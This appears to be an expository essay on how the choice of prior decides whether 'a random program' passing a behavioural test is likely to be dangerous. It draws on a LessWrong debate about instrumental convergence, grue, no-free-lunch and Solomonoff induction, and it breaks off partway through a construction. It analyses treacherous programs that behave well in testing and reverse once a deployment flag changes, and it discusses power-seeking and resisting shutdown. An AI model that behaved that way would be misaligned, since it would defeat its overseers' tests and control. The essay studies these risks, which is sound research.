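# Random programs selected by a behavioural test, and how much the choice of prior matters

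## What "a random program" was taken to mean

Engineers build modern AI systems by choosing a task and a way of scoring attempts at it, then having a computer search a very large space of possible programs for one that scores well. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, and usually nobody can read it afterwards. People who want to know whether such a program would be dangerous therefore tend to reason about it as if it had been picked at random from all the programs that could do the task, and ask what a typical one is like. They usually call it "a random program". The phrase has a meaning only once somebody specifies how likely each program is before anyone looks at what it does, and what a program must do to remain a candidate.

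An exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, depended on what "a random program" meant. On 27 January 2018 a user named zulupineapple published *Against Instrumental Convergence*, which disputes the idea that every sufficiently intelligent agent would try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The post bases its argument on a claim about "mindspace", meaning all possible minds, or all algorithms that meet some definition of intelligence. Most of them, zulupineapple wrote, "do not share any properties that we have not selected for". On this view, somebody who searches for a mind that can run a paperclip factory will most likely get one that runs it just well enough to pass. Mindspace does include a mind that would go on to turn the universe into paperclips, but it also includes a great many that would finish the job and sit idle, so zulupineapple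 concluded that random search is "relatively safe".

In the post, zulupineapple called it a rationalization of not finding the AI threat inevitable, and admitted to having checked none of its claims about what mindspace contains. Another caveat was that utility maximizers, programs that score every outcome and pick the action with the highest expected score, may be uncommon and still be the smallest minds that can pass a given test. This caveat deserves more attention than it got.

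A commenter then asked what "random program" meant. The natural reading is a draw from some probability distribution over all programs, but the post had not specified one. Without it, the commenter argued, statements about what a random program would probably do have almost no content, because anyone making such a statement can choose a distribution that makes it true. If at least one dangerous program and at least one harmless program pass the test, putting 99% of the probability on the dangerous one makes a random program almost certainly dangerous, while putting it on the harmless one makes zulupineapple right.

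"Most programs" has no default meaning. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinity instead of one. One can instead count the programs of up to n bits and let n grow, but the fraction with a given property may not converge, and it depends on the programming language.

Zulupineapple's answer began "Frankly I don't think it matters" but went on to give a definition. A random program is drawn from a "natural length-based distribution" over all Turing machines, or maybe over all neural networks, after removing every machine that fails some fairly simple check on its output, such as whether it labels a given set of cat pictures correctly. The remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Zulupineapple also used the term more loosely to mean "nearly anything that's not entirely intentional", and illustrated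 this with a search for high ground on a map. In response to the objection, zulupineapple said the conclusions would hold under any distribution "aside from some convoluted ones" and invited the commenter to prove otherwise.

The definition is good and precise enough to work with. The robustness claim came with no argument, and elsewhere in the thread zulupineapple conceded having struggled to find "anything even remotely rigorous". The claim still has some substance, because the commenter's trick writes a particular dangerous program into the description of the distribution, which can fairly be called "convoluted". But nobody in the thread said when a distribution becomes convoluted. The phrase "or maybe all neural networks" already replaces one space with another that has a different natural distribution. The caveat about the smallest minds becomes a problem under a distribution that favours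 short programs. If the shortest programs that pass are simple utility maximizers, they could be likely to be selected even if they make up a small fraction of the programs that pass.

### Machines, priors and length

A program is a finite list of instructions, and one can always write it as a string of zeros and ones. The string's effect depends on the machine that runs it. The standard mathematical model of such a machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a long tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines its next move from its current state and the symbol under the head. One Turing machine might add numbers and another might sort lists. A universal Turing machine can do the job of any other if its tape first holds a description of that machine. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory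 never ran out.

There are many universal machines, much as there are many programming languages, and the length of a program depends on which machine runs it. Any universal machine can run any other's programs if a fixed string, called a translator, is placed in front of them. If the translator that lets machine A run machine B's programs is c bits long, then anything B can do with a program of L bits, A can do with one of L + c bits.

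A prior assigns probabilities to a set of possibilities before some piece of evidence comes in. Conditioning on the evidence means removing the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they sum to one again. The result is the posterior. For example, each face of a fair die starts with probability 1/6. If we learn that the roll was even, we remove 1, 3 and 5, and the other three faces rise to 1/3 each. Conditioning of this kind never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two remaining possibilities, which matters a great deal below.

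In the LessWrong recipe the possibilities are programs and the evidence is that the program passed the test. The length-based prior gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^-L, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Write |p| for the length of program p in bits. The posterior is then

P(p | pass) = 2^-|p| / (the sum of 2^-|q| over all programs q that pass)

for a program p that passes, and zero for one that fails. Suppose that two programs both label every cat picture correctly, one of them 100 bits long and the other 110. The shorter is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to come out of the draw. That was the ratio before the test as well.

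The formula doesn't work if the sum in its denominator is infinite, as it would be with ordinary strings. Suppose a program of k bits passes and the machine ignores whatever follows it on the tape. Then every string that begins with those k bits also passes. There are 2^(L-k) such strings of length L, each with weight 2^-L, so they contribute 2^-k to the sum at every length L ≥ k. Since there are infinitely many such lengths, the sum is infinite.

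If each program p has weight 2^-|p|, where |p| is its length in bits, the total weight can be kept from exceeding one by admitting only self-delimiting programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The machine can then tell from the bits themselves where a program stops. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on form such a set, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on sum to one. The total can never exceed one because, if each bit is chosen by a fair coin toss, the chance that the tosses begin with p is 2^-|p|. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their chances sum to at most one. If the total is less than one, dividing each weight by it makes the weights sum to one.

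Nobody could carry out the discarding step in full, because some programs run forever and there is no general method for determining whether a program will eventually produce an answer. The posterior is still exactly defined, and one can prove results about it.

With the posterior in hand, the LessWrong dispute comes down to the size of one number:

P(dangerous | pass) = (total weight of the dangerous programs that pass) / (total weight of all programs that pass)

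Zulupineapple accepted that selecting for a task probably makes this number higher than in some larger set of programs, but thought it was still "pretty small".

### What the prior is spread over

So far the prior has been over programs. It could also be over the weights of a neural network or over input-output functions, and people switch between these with little warning, as zulupineapple did with "or maybe".

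A function, in the mathematical sense, is a pairing of inputs with outputs, such as pictures with the labels "cat" and "not cat". It doesn't specify how to work out the output. A program is one way of doing so, and for any function that a program can compute, there are infinitely many programs that compute it. For example, one program doubles a number by multiplying it by two, another adds the number to itself, and a third does either after a thousand pointless steps. A prior over programs therefore also defines a prior over functions. The probability of a function is the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it, so a function has a high probability if it has at least one very short program, or a great many that are nearly as short.

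Network weights are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network of fixed design. They are continuous, so a prior spreads probability over a space of many dimensions, for instance by drawing each weight independently from a bell curve. A function's share is the total probability of the settings that compute it. Here too, many settings give the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. This prior makes no reference to program length, so whether simple functions take up more of the space has to be established by theorem or experiment, whereas the length-based prior builds in that preference from the start.

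A prior placed directly on functions skips both kinds of machinery and simply says how likely each input-output pairing is.

A test like the cat-picture one checks only outputs, so two programs that compute the same function either both pass or both fail, and they also behave the same on pictures outside the test. Untested behaviour therefore depends only on which function a program computes. The choice among sampling programs, weights or functions matters because each assigns a different probability to a given function.

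### Which programs count as dangerous

The thesis zulupineapple set out to attack is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces it with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller doesn't know what it is for, but would guess that some intelligence built it for a purpose, because making almost anything efficiently requires moving materials and energy. Resources and continued existence help with nearly any project. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad gives the version that matters for AI risk, which is that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals and will therefore pursue it. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn that into theorems since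 2015, and Thorstad examines how much those theorems bear on the chance of a catastrophe.

Part of this literature is about random desires rather than random programs, and the two are easy to confuse. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* starts from Bostrom's view that intelligence doesn't rule out any goal, so a superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or to dance the Macarena. Gallow then grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks whether such an AI would tend to seek power. This assumes that the AI has desires, whereas Zulupineapple's complaint is that a program drawn from the space of programs may not have any.

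The two disputes fit together in a line of arithmetic. Call a program goal-directed if it chooses its outputs by predicting their consequences and preferring some of those consequences to others, and write G for that property. Then

P(dangerous | pass) = P(G | pass) × P(dangerous | G, pass) + P(not G | pass) × P(dangerous | not G, pass)

Arguments for instrumental convergence are about P(dangerous | G, pass), while the LessWrong post is mostly about P(G | pass). One can accept everything the theorems prove and still think that very few passing programs are goal-directed, or reject the theorems and still worry about the last term. One also can't simply use Gallow's random desires for the middle of the formula, because a length-based prior counts a program's goals as part of its length, so goals that take many bits to write down will be rare.

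A definition of goal-directedness needs to refer to the program's internal workings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some utility function. In the post, zulupineapple wrote that every agent may have such a function, but that it would merely encode the agent's decision procedure and be at least as complex as the agent itself, so its existence implies nothing about power or survival. This seems right, and it removes the quickest argument that every capable program is really a goal-seeker.

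Another commenter argued that many programs that look nothing like a textbook maximizer still backchain, meaning that they start from an outcome and work backwards to the steps that would bring it about. The technique is so useful that most competent programs would be expected to use it in some form, and a program that reasons this way could well notice that power opens up more outcomes. Zulupineapple replied that a program can understand the consequences of its actions without acting for their sake. A paperclip maker might know that destroying the Earth would yield more paperclips and still not do it. On this view, the share of random programs that explicitly predict the future "could be 1% and it could be 99%", but hardly any would have the motivations that the thesis needs. Predicting an outcome is different from preferring it, and the definition of G keeps that distinction. The thread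 offers only intuition about how often programs that predict outcomes also have preferences about them.

Even a goal-directed program may be harmless if its choices affect nothing that matters. Zulupineapple's example was a chess program that represents winning as a goal and searches for ways to achieve it, but only among chess moves. Its search would never include resisting shutdown or drugging its opponent. A commenter answered that the program would still show convergence within chess, by repeatedly using subplans that help in many positions, and that the unsafe programs are those that plan in terms of the natural world. Together, these remarks suggest that a program is dangerous only if it plans and its plans deal with things like people, computers and off switches.

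Philosophers still disagree about which means are instrumentally convergent. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that preserving one's own goals is not, because an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take a required means to any goal it still has. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, continue to cite convergence as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation. A workable definition of danger should not depend on how this dispute is resolved, so a dangerous program is defined here as one that passes the test and would seek power or cause serious harm in situations that the test did not include. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, it treats a chess planner the same as an enormous table that lists the same move for every position. Only the planner is goal-directed,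 but both compute the same function and would therefore do the same harm.

Safety also covers accidents, which the post mostly set aside. When challenged on this, zulupineapple agreed that "stupid training rewards will result in stupid programs" and said that the post had only denied that they would be instrumentally convergent. That is a fair reply, but the argument then doesn't justify the phrase "relatively safe", because a program with no goals can still wreck a chemical plant if somebody puts it in charge of one.

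### What a test leaves open

The thread used shutdown as an example of what a test can leave open. zulupineapple argued that an agent whose training never includes being turned off is unlikely to resist it. The test in that case contains no information about shutdown, so the claim that resistance is unlikely must rest on something else. An article in Scientific American draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of gap. It compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at some exact later moment. Both give the same results on every test that researchers can safely run, so the article argues that nobody can ever reliably extrapolate from safe tests to dangerous situations. But the matching results show only that both functions survive the tests. How worried to be about the treacherous one depends on its share of the posterior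 probability, which can't be found by counting the functions that survive.

Formally, the prior always determines the relative probabilities of the programs that pass the test, because conditioning on a pass leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. If specifying "until I gain power" and the exact moment takes 50 extra bits on some universal machine, a program with that clause starts out 2^50 times less likely than the same program without it, and remains so however many safe tests both pass. On a machine with the clause built in, the difference could shrink to almost nothing, though Zulupineapple would presumably call that machine convoluted. The substantive question is whether priors that nobody would call convoluted, such as program length on an ordinary machine, length with a penalty for running time, or the random weights of a neural network, give roughly the same P(dangerous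 | pass) for the same test.

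## One small test under three priors, worked by hand

With only three input bits, x1, x2 and x3, we can list every function and work out every probability by hand. The right answer is always x1. The bit x2 is a flag that is 0 in every test case and 1 after deployment, and x3 is an irrelevant detail that varies freely in both settings.

Three bits make eight possible inputs. A function gives each input a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 functions. The test consists of the four inputs where the flag, x2, is 0, and a function passes if it answers x1 on all four. Its other four answers can be anything, so 2^4 = 16 functions pass. One is the intended rule, x1. Another is x1 XOR x2, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. This function equals x1 when the flag is 0 and the opposite of x1 when the flag is 1, so it is right on every test input and wrong on all the others. It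 represents the dangerous program, which gives true answers until it has gained power. The other 14 functions do various things after deployment, when the flag is 1, such as always answering 1 or copying x3.

### Every function equally likely

The first prior gives all 256 functions the same probability. Conditioning on a pass leaves 16 equally likely functions. After deployment, when the flag is 1, the answers to the four possible inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The intended rule gets all four right, four functions get three right, six get two, four get one, and the reversing function gets none. The intended rule and the reversing function each have a probability of about 6%.

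This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with the same 256 functions, using bowls of oatmeal whose temperature, colour and smell determine whether they are tasty. Once a learner has seen six of the eight kinds of bowl, four labelings remain possible. Whatever the learner guesses about the last two kinds, it will be completely right under one labeling, half right under two and completely wrong under one, so its average error is 1/2. The same counting works for any training set that leaves some inputs out. If every labeling is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on unseen inputs, which for two labels is the error of random guessing.

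Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this conclusion depends on the uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. They quote an earlier critique that called it "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". George Boole noticed the same thing in 1854. If every ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the rest, the balls already drawn give no information about the next one. Wolpert replied that as many priors favour one algorithm as favour its rival, which makes the uniform case the average one. But this count weights all priors equally, just as the theorem weights all labelings equally, so the same objection applies.

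A weaker theorem still holds without any prior. For any rule that turns data into predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. A learner therefore needs some bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. In the random-program recipe, the prior supplies all of this bias.

A uniform prior over functions gives the intended rule a 1-in-16 chance, however natural that rule is. It is therefore not neutral about deployment, though it may look like the neutral choice for somebody who knows nothing about the search. It also depends on the decision to count functions. Giving equal weight to something else would produce a different answer, just as the probabilities in Bertrand's paradox depend on how a chord of a circle is drawn "at random".

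### Weighting formulas by length

The next prior favours functions with short formulas. The language has seven symbols: x1, x2, x3, NOT, AND, OR and XOR. Each symbol gets a three-bit code, which leaves one of the eight possible codes unused. Formulas are in prefix notation, which puts each operation before its inputs, so "x1 XOR x2" becomes "XOR x1 x2". A reader can tell where a formula ends without brackets or an end marker, so the formulas are self-delimiting, as the length-based prior requires.

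The intended rule, x1, is one symbol and takes 3 bits. The reversing rule, XOR x1 x2, is three symbols and takes 9 bits. If each function gets the weight of its shortest formula, the odds are 2^-3 to 2^-9, or 64 to 1 in favour of the intended rule.

The intended rule's share of the posterior depends on the other passing functions as well. These are the lengths of their shortest formulas, with weights relative to that of x1:

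| Bits | Passing functions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x1 | 1 | 1.00000 |
| 9 | XOR x1 x2, and OR x1 x2 | 1/64 | 0.03125 |
| 12 | AND x1 NOT x2 | 1/512 | 0.00195 |
| 15 | two functions | 1/4,096 | 0.00049 |
| 18 | four functions | 1/32,768 | 0.00012 |
| 21 | five functions | 1/262,144 | 0.00002 |
| 24 | one function | 1/2,097,152 | under 0.00001 |

The weights sum to 1.03383, so the intended rule has probability 1/1.03383, or 96.7%. The reversing rule and OR x1 x2, which outputs 1 on every input after deployment, each have probability 1.5%. The other 13 functions together have about 0.25%. A drawn function labels the deployment input 110 (x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0) correctly 98.3% of the time, compared with 50% under the uniform prior.

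Counting only the shortest formula for each function is a simplification. XOR x2 x1 also computes the reversing rule in 9 bits, while no other formula for x1 is as short as x1 itself. Adding up every formula for each function lowers the odds to a little under 30 to 1 and the intended rule's share to around 91%.

So a preference for short formulas has a large effect here, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the prior is no longer uniform. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves more generally that a learner with a simplicity prior does well on all sufficiently simple problems, provided the training data are well chosen. The paper also gives an example of how bad data spoil the learner's performance. Four test cases that all have the flag at 0 are bad data in this sense. They contain no information about the flag, so the 97% depends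 entirely on the formula language.

### A language in which the reversal is simple

Another language keeps the length rule, the three bits per symbol and the four operations, but replaces the basic symbol x1 with y1, which stands for x1 XOR x2. Programs can still express x1 as XOR y1 x2, because applying XOR with x2 a second time undoes the first.

The two rules have now swapped lengths. The reversing rule is the single symbol y1, which takes 3 bits, and the intended rule takes 9, so the odds of the intended rule against the reversing rule are 1 to 64. Because y1 equals x1 on every test case, the passing functions have the same list of lengths as in the old language, only attached to different functions, and the table doesn't need to be recomputed. The reversing rule has probability 96.7% and the intended rule 1.5%. A drawn function labels the input 110 correctly 3% of the time.

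Nelson Goodman invented a puzzle with this structure in the mid-twentieth century. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) quotes the definition: "grue" applies to things examined before some future time t if and only if they are green, and to other things if and only if they are blue. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after t. In the three-bit example, x1 corresponds to colour, the flag to whether t has passed, and y1 to grue.

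Goodman answered the objection that grue is artificial because its definition includes a date. He pointed out that somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", which includes a date too. The two definitions have the same form, as do y1 = x1 XOR x2 and x1 = y1 XOR x2, and nothing in the algebra makes x1 or y1 the more natural symbol.

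*Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) works through the emerald puzzle with three priors that parallel the three here. There are two emeralds, each green or blue, and the first is green. If all four colour sequences are equally likely, the chance that the second is green is 1/2. If instead the numbers of green emeralds (none, one or two) are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. If the numbers of grue emeralds are equally likely, it is 1/3, so a green emerald is evidence that the next one is blue. *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?* (Lauc, 2018) connects the puzzle to the no-free-lunch theorem. For every concept that a learner generalises correctly, there is a "grue" version that agrees on the training data and differs everywhere else. In an average over all concepts, the learner's gains on one are cancelled by its losses on the other.

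### Whether something can break the tie

Most philosophers think that green is a better predicate than grue, and several have tried to say why without appealing to the language. Neth argues from random sampling in *Random Emeralds*. If we examine emeralds in a random order that doesn't depend on their colours, then every ordering of a given mix of colours is equally likely, and "all grue" requires one particular ordering, with all the green ones first. For ten emeralds with the switch after the fifth, the prior probability of "all grue" can't exceed 1/252, while "all green" has no such limit.

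This seems a good answer for emeralds, but it doesn't carry over to the flag, because the testers did not sample the inputs at random. Every test case has the flag at 0 and every later case has it at 1. The answer also assumes that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on when it is examined, and this assumption has no obvious counterpart for programs. An emerald can't react to being examined, but a program receives the flag as an input, and the dispute is about whether its answers depend on the flag.

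Norton looks for the difference in facts outside the two definitions. Gems of one type generally share their physical properties, including colour, and no similar regularity holds for grue. In the three-bit case, the relevant facts would be about how the program is produced. If the inputs arrive as x1, x2 and x3, there is a reason to treat x1 as basic. If a sensor reports only whether the first two bits differ, the input is y1, and computing x1 takes extra work. This is a sensible way to choose between the languages, but it requires knowing how the search works, which the phrase "a natural length-based distribution" doesn't specify.

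In *No Model, No Inference*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a hypothesis has an objective prior probability only if it describes a possible outcome of a chance process. He thinks the usual debate asks for priors that don't exist, because nobody drew the laws of nature at random. This objection is much weaker for random programs, which are drawn at random, provided that somebody specifies the prior.

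Saying that the prior should favour simplicity does not specify which prior to use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that every prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always assign short codes to likely items and long codes to unlikely ones. This is true even of the uniform prior, whose language describes a function by listing its eight answers, so every description is 8 bits long.

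Zulupineapple made an exception only for convoluted distributions, and neither formula language looks very convoluted. They have the same number of symbols and the same operations, and writing either one's basic symbol in the other takes only two extra symbols, or 6 bits. That is a small difference, but the original gap between the two rules was also 6 bits, so it was enough to turn odds of 64 to 1 into 1 to 64. The next section gives the general bound on how much such a difference can change the odds.

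### What a further test case can change

The test had no effect on any of these odds, because conditioning on a pass doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two passing functions. Sober makes the same point about green and grue. Both hypotheses imply that the emeralds examined so far are green, so any difference in their posterior probabilities must come from their priors. A pass is evidence for the intended rule in the sense that it raises that rule's probability, but it raises the probability of the reversing rule by the same factor. Under the uniform prior, both go from 1/256 to 1/16.

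More tests with the flag at 0 don't help. If ten irrelevant bits replaced x3, a tester could run all 2,048 inputs that have the flag at 0 without changing the odds between x1 and x1 XOR x2.

A single case with the flag at 1 does separate them. Suppose that the tester adds the input 110, whose right answer is 1, and then the input 010, whose right answer is 0. The probability of the intended rule changes as follows, again using shortest formulas:

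| Prior | Four cases with flag 0 | Adding 110 | Adding 010 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Formula length, x1 basic | 96.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Formula length, y1 basic | 1.5% | 49.9% | 99.8% |

The input 110 eliminates the reversing rule under every prior, however probable it was. In the language with y1, the intended rule is then almost as probable as OR x1 x2, which also outputs 1 on this input. The input 010 eliminates OR x1 x2. After these two cases, the formula languages, which disagreed at first, give the intended rule the same probability to within a fraction of a percent. The uniform prior still gives it only 25%, because two inputs remain untested and, under that prior, the output on one input carries no information about the output on another.

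In this example the tester can set x2 to 1. In other cases, the flag might be anything that distinguishes deployment from testing, such as a date, a connection to the internet or the chance to do real damage. The tester can then set the flag to 1 only by giving the program the same inputs it would receive in deployment.

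## A coin-tossed program on a universal machine

The formula languages of the three-bit example could express only 256 functions. A universal machine can run any program, and a standard way to draw one at random is to toss a fair coin for each bit of the machine's input. Ray Solomonoff proposed the resulting prior in 1964 as a general method of prediction, and Leonid Levin later made the mathematics rigorous. This prior is the most obvious candidate for zulupineapple's "natural length-based distribution".

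The usual machine for this purpose has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and a work tape. Each time the machine reads another input bit, a coin toss determines its value. The probability of getting a given program is therefore exactly its weight under the length-based prior. For tests like the cat-picture one, the machine also needs a tape that holds the question, so that a program turns questions into answers. P_U(A) denotes the probability that coin tosses fed to machine U produce a program for some function in the set A. This probability counts every program for a function, not only the shortest.

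### What a change of machine can do to the odds

Let U and V be two universal machines. Suppose a c1-bit translator lets U run V's programs, and a c2-bit translator lets V run U's. Then for any function, the shortest program on U is at most c1 bits longer than the shortest on V, and at most c2 bits shorter. This is the invariance theorem, and the two constants are the same for all functions.

A similar argument works for probabilities. The first c1 tosses fed to U spell out the translator with probability 2^-c1, and U then does with the remaining tosses exactly what V would have done. So for any set A of functions,

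P_U(A) ≥ 2^-c1 × P_V(A)  and  P_V(A) ≥ 2^-c2 × P_U(A).

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives the inequality in this form for the prediction of sequences. Now let D be the dangerous functions that pass a test and H the harmless ones that pass. Applying the left inequality to D and the right one to H, and dividing, gives

P_U(D) / P_U(H) ≥ 2^-(c1+c2) × P_V(D) / P_V(H).

Exchanging D and H gives a matching upper limit. These ratios are also the posterior odds, because conditioning on a pass doesn't change them. A change of machine can therefore multiply or divide the posterior odds by at most 2^(c1+c2). The two constants add because one machine may favour D while the other favours H. In the three-bit example, the lengths of the two rules changed by 6 bits each in opposite directions, so the odds changed by the full factor of 2^12.

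With translators of 100 bits each way, the factor is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A bound this large allows odds of 10^30 to 1 in favour of harmless programs on one machine and 10^30 to 1 in favour of dangerous ones on the other. A hundred bits is roughly a dozen characters of ordinary text, and translators between real programming languages are usually far longer.

The bound can also support a claim that a result is robust to the choice of machine. Suppose that on one machine the dangerous functions that pass the test have a total weight less than 2^-300 times that of the harmless ones. On any other machine, if the translators to and from the first are at most 100 bits each, that ratio stays below 2^-100. But the margin must exceed the combined length of the two translators, and it must hold for the whole class of dangerous functions. If a treacherous program is less likely only because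 it needs a 50-bit clause such as "until I gain power", two 25-bit translators are enough for the bound to allow even odds.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of how drastic the effect can be. Toss a coin a million times and call the result s. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so random input makes it print s with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. Now build a second machine that prints s if its input starts with 0, and runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine if it starts with 1. The second machine is also universal, since a one-bit translator lets it run every ordinary program, but it prints s more than half the time. A translator that lets the ordinary machine run the second machine's programs has to contain s, which takes about a million bits.

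The same trick works when programs are selected by a test. Suppose the initial 0 stands for one particular dangerous function that passes, and a random program on the ordinary machine passes with probability 2^-20. On the rigged machine, the dangerous function has a prior probability of at least 1/2, while all the other functions that pass share at most 2^-21. After conditioning on passing, the dangerous function has more than 99.9999% of the posterior. A harder test would increase its share further, because it would rule out more of the other functions.

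People who work on algorithmic information theory, which studies program length, know this and mostly aren't troubled by it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes them as treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for questions about very long strings, where a fixed number of bits hardly matters. But "a random program that passes the test is probably harmless" can't be a theorem by that standard, because it is false on the rigged machine. Anybody who believes it needs an additional premise about which machines count.

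### Whether more data removes the difference

The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it is an issue only for short sequences. In their setting, bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor, M, states a probability for it. M gets these probabilities by conditioning Solomonoff's prior on all the bits so far. Suppose that the sequence is the output of a program K bits long. If we take the probability that M gave to each bit that actually arrived, and add up how far each of these fell short of 1, then

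total shortfall ≤ K × ln 2,

even if the sequence never ends.

The proof uses M's probability for the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities M gave to the actual bits. This product is at least 2^-K, because the coin tosses produce the generating program with that probability. The negative natural logarithms of the individual probabilities therefore sum to at most K × ln 2. For any probability p, the shortfall 1 − p is never more than −ln p, so the shortfalls also sum to at most K × ln 2. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total shortfall is at most 693 over the whole sequence. M can also give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each time at least halves the product, which cannot fall below 2^-1000.

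On another machine the generating program might be 100 bits longer, which would raise the limit from 1,000 such occasions to 1,100. Over a billion predictions the difference is negligible. Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest putting background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, at the front of the sequence, so that the predictor never has to start from a short one. This seems a good answer to the complaint that Solomonoff's method is useless for prediction because it depends on the machine.

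Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that any two normalised Solomonoff priors almost surely come to agree about the entire future, not only the next bit. "Almost surely" allows for exceptions on a set of sequences with total probability zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that every pair of Solomonoff's predictors has such sequences, on which their predictions never converge.

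For random programs, the more serious limitation is that all these results concern a predictor that keeps seeing new bits. Whenever M makes a bad prediction, the next bit reduces the weight of the programs responsible. A behavioural test, by contrast, ends. Somebody then draws one program from the posterior and uses it, and nothing that happens later changes the draw. The theorem also doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so they could all come when the flag first changes from 0 to 1. A predictor of bits can recover from those errors, but a program running a chemical plant may not be able to.

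Rathmanner and Hutter give another bound, on errors still to come, that makes the dependence on past data explicit. After n bits, the expected future error is at most

(K(source | data) + K(n)) × ln 2 + a constant,

where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n, and K(source | data) is the length of the shortest program for the source when that program can consult the data so far. They illustrate it with a sequence that repeats one complicated image for ever. If the image takes a million bits to describe, the bound is enormous at the start, but after a single copy it is tiny, because a short program can copy what has already appeared. If the future is very different from the past, on the other hand, the data help little and the bound stays nearly as weak as it was at the start. Deployment under conditions that the test never included may well be like this.

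Their analysis of unbroken runs applies to programs that behave well up to some moment and then change. After n ones in a row, M's probability that the next bit is a zero is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, because a program that prints exactly n ones and then a zero has to specify n. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a break after 1,000,000 ones than to one after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Both probabilities are very small, and the sum over all n is finite, so a change at some arbitrary moment poses little risk under this prior. But the constant factor depends on the machine, and a program that changes its behaviour when the flag is 1 doesn't need to specify n.

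Neth's own objection is that two standard defences of Solomonoff's prior can't be used together. Critics complain that the prior depends on the choice of machine and that no algorithm can compute it. Defenders answer the first complaint with convergence and the second with computable approximations. Neth argues that these approximations need not converge.

The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, it builds a sequence by working out the predictor's probabilities at each step and writing down a bit to which the predictor gives no more than one half. The sequence is computable, because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it and gives the whole sequence probability zero. A different approximation will often fail on different sequences, and may give positive probability to a sequence that the original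 one rules out. In that case the convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the two priors to agree about what has probability zero. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

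One could accept only approximations that miss the same patterns, but that would rule out some computable patterns before seeing any data, which Solomonoff's prior was designed to avoid. The dilemma seems real, and it matters here because any search an engineer can run is computable. Two such searches might keep disagreeing however much data they shared.

### The dogmatic prior

A badly chosen machine can do lasting damage when the learner also decides what it will observe. Leike and Hutter proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

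To build the dogmatic prior, choose any computable policy, meaning a rule that says what to do after every possible history. It could be "do nothing". Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Then define a special environment, ν. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ, with the same probabilities. After the first departure from the policy, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Finally, choose a small number ε and mix the two:

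ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment that had positive weight under ξ still has some under ξ', so ξ' also counts as a universal prior.

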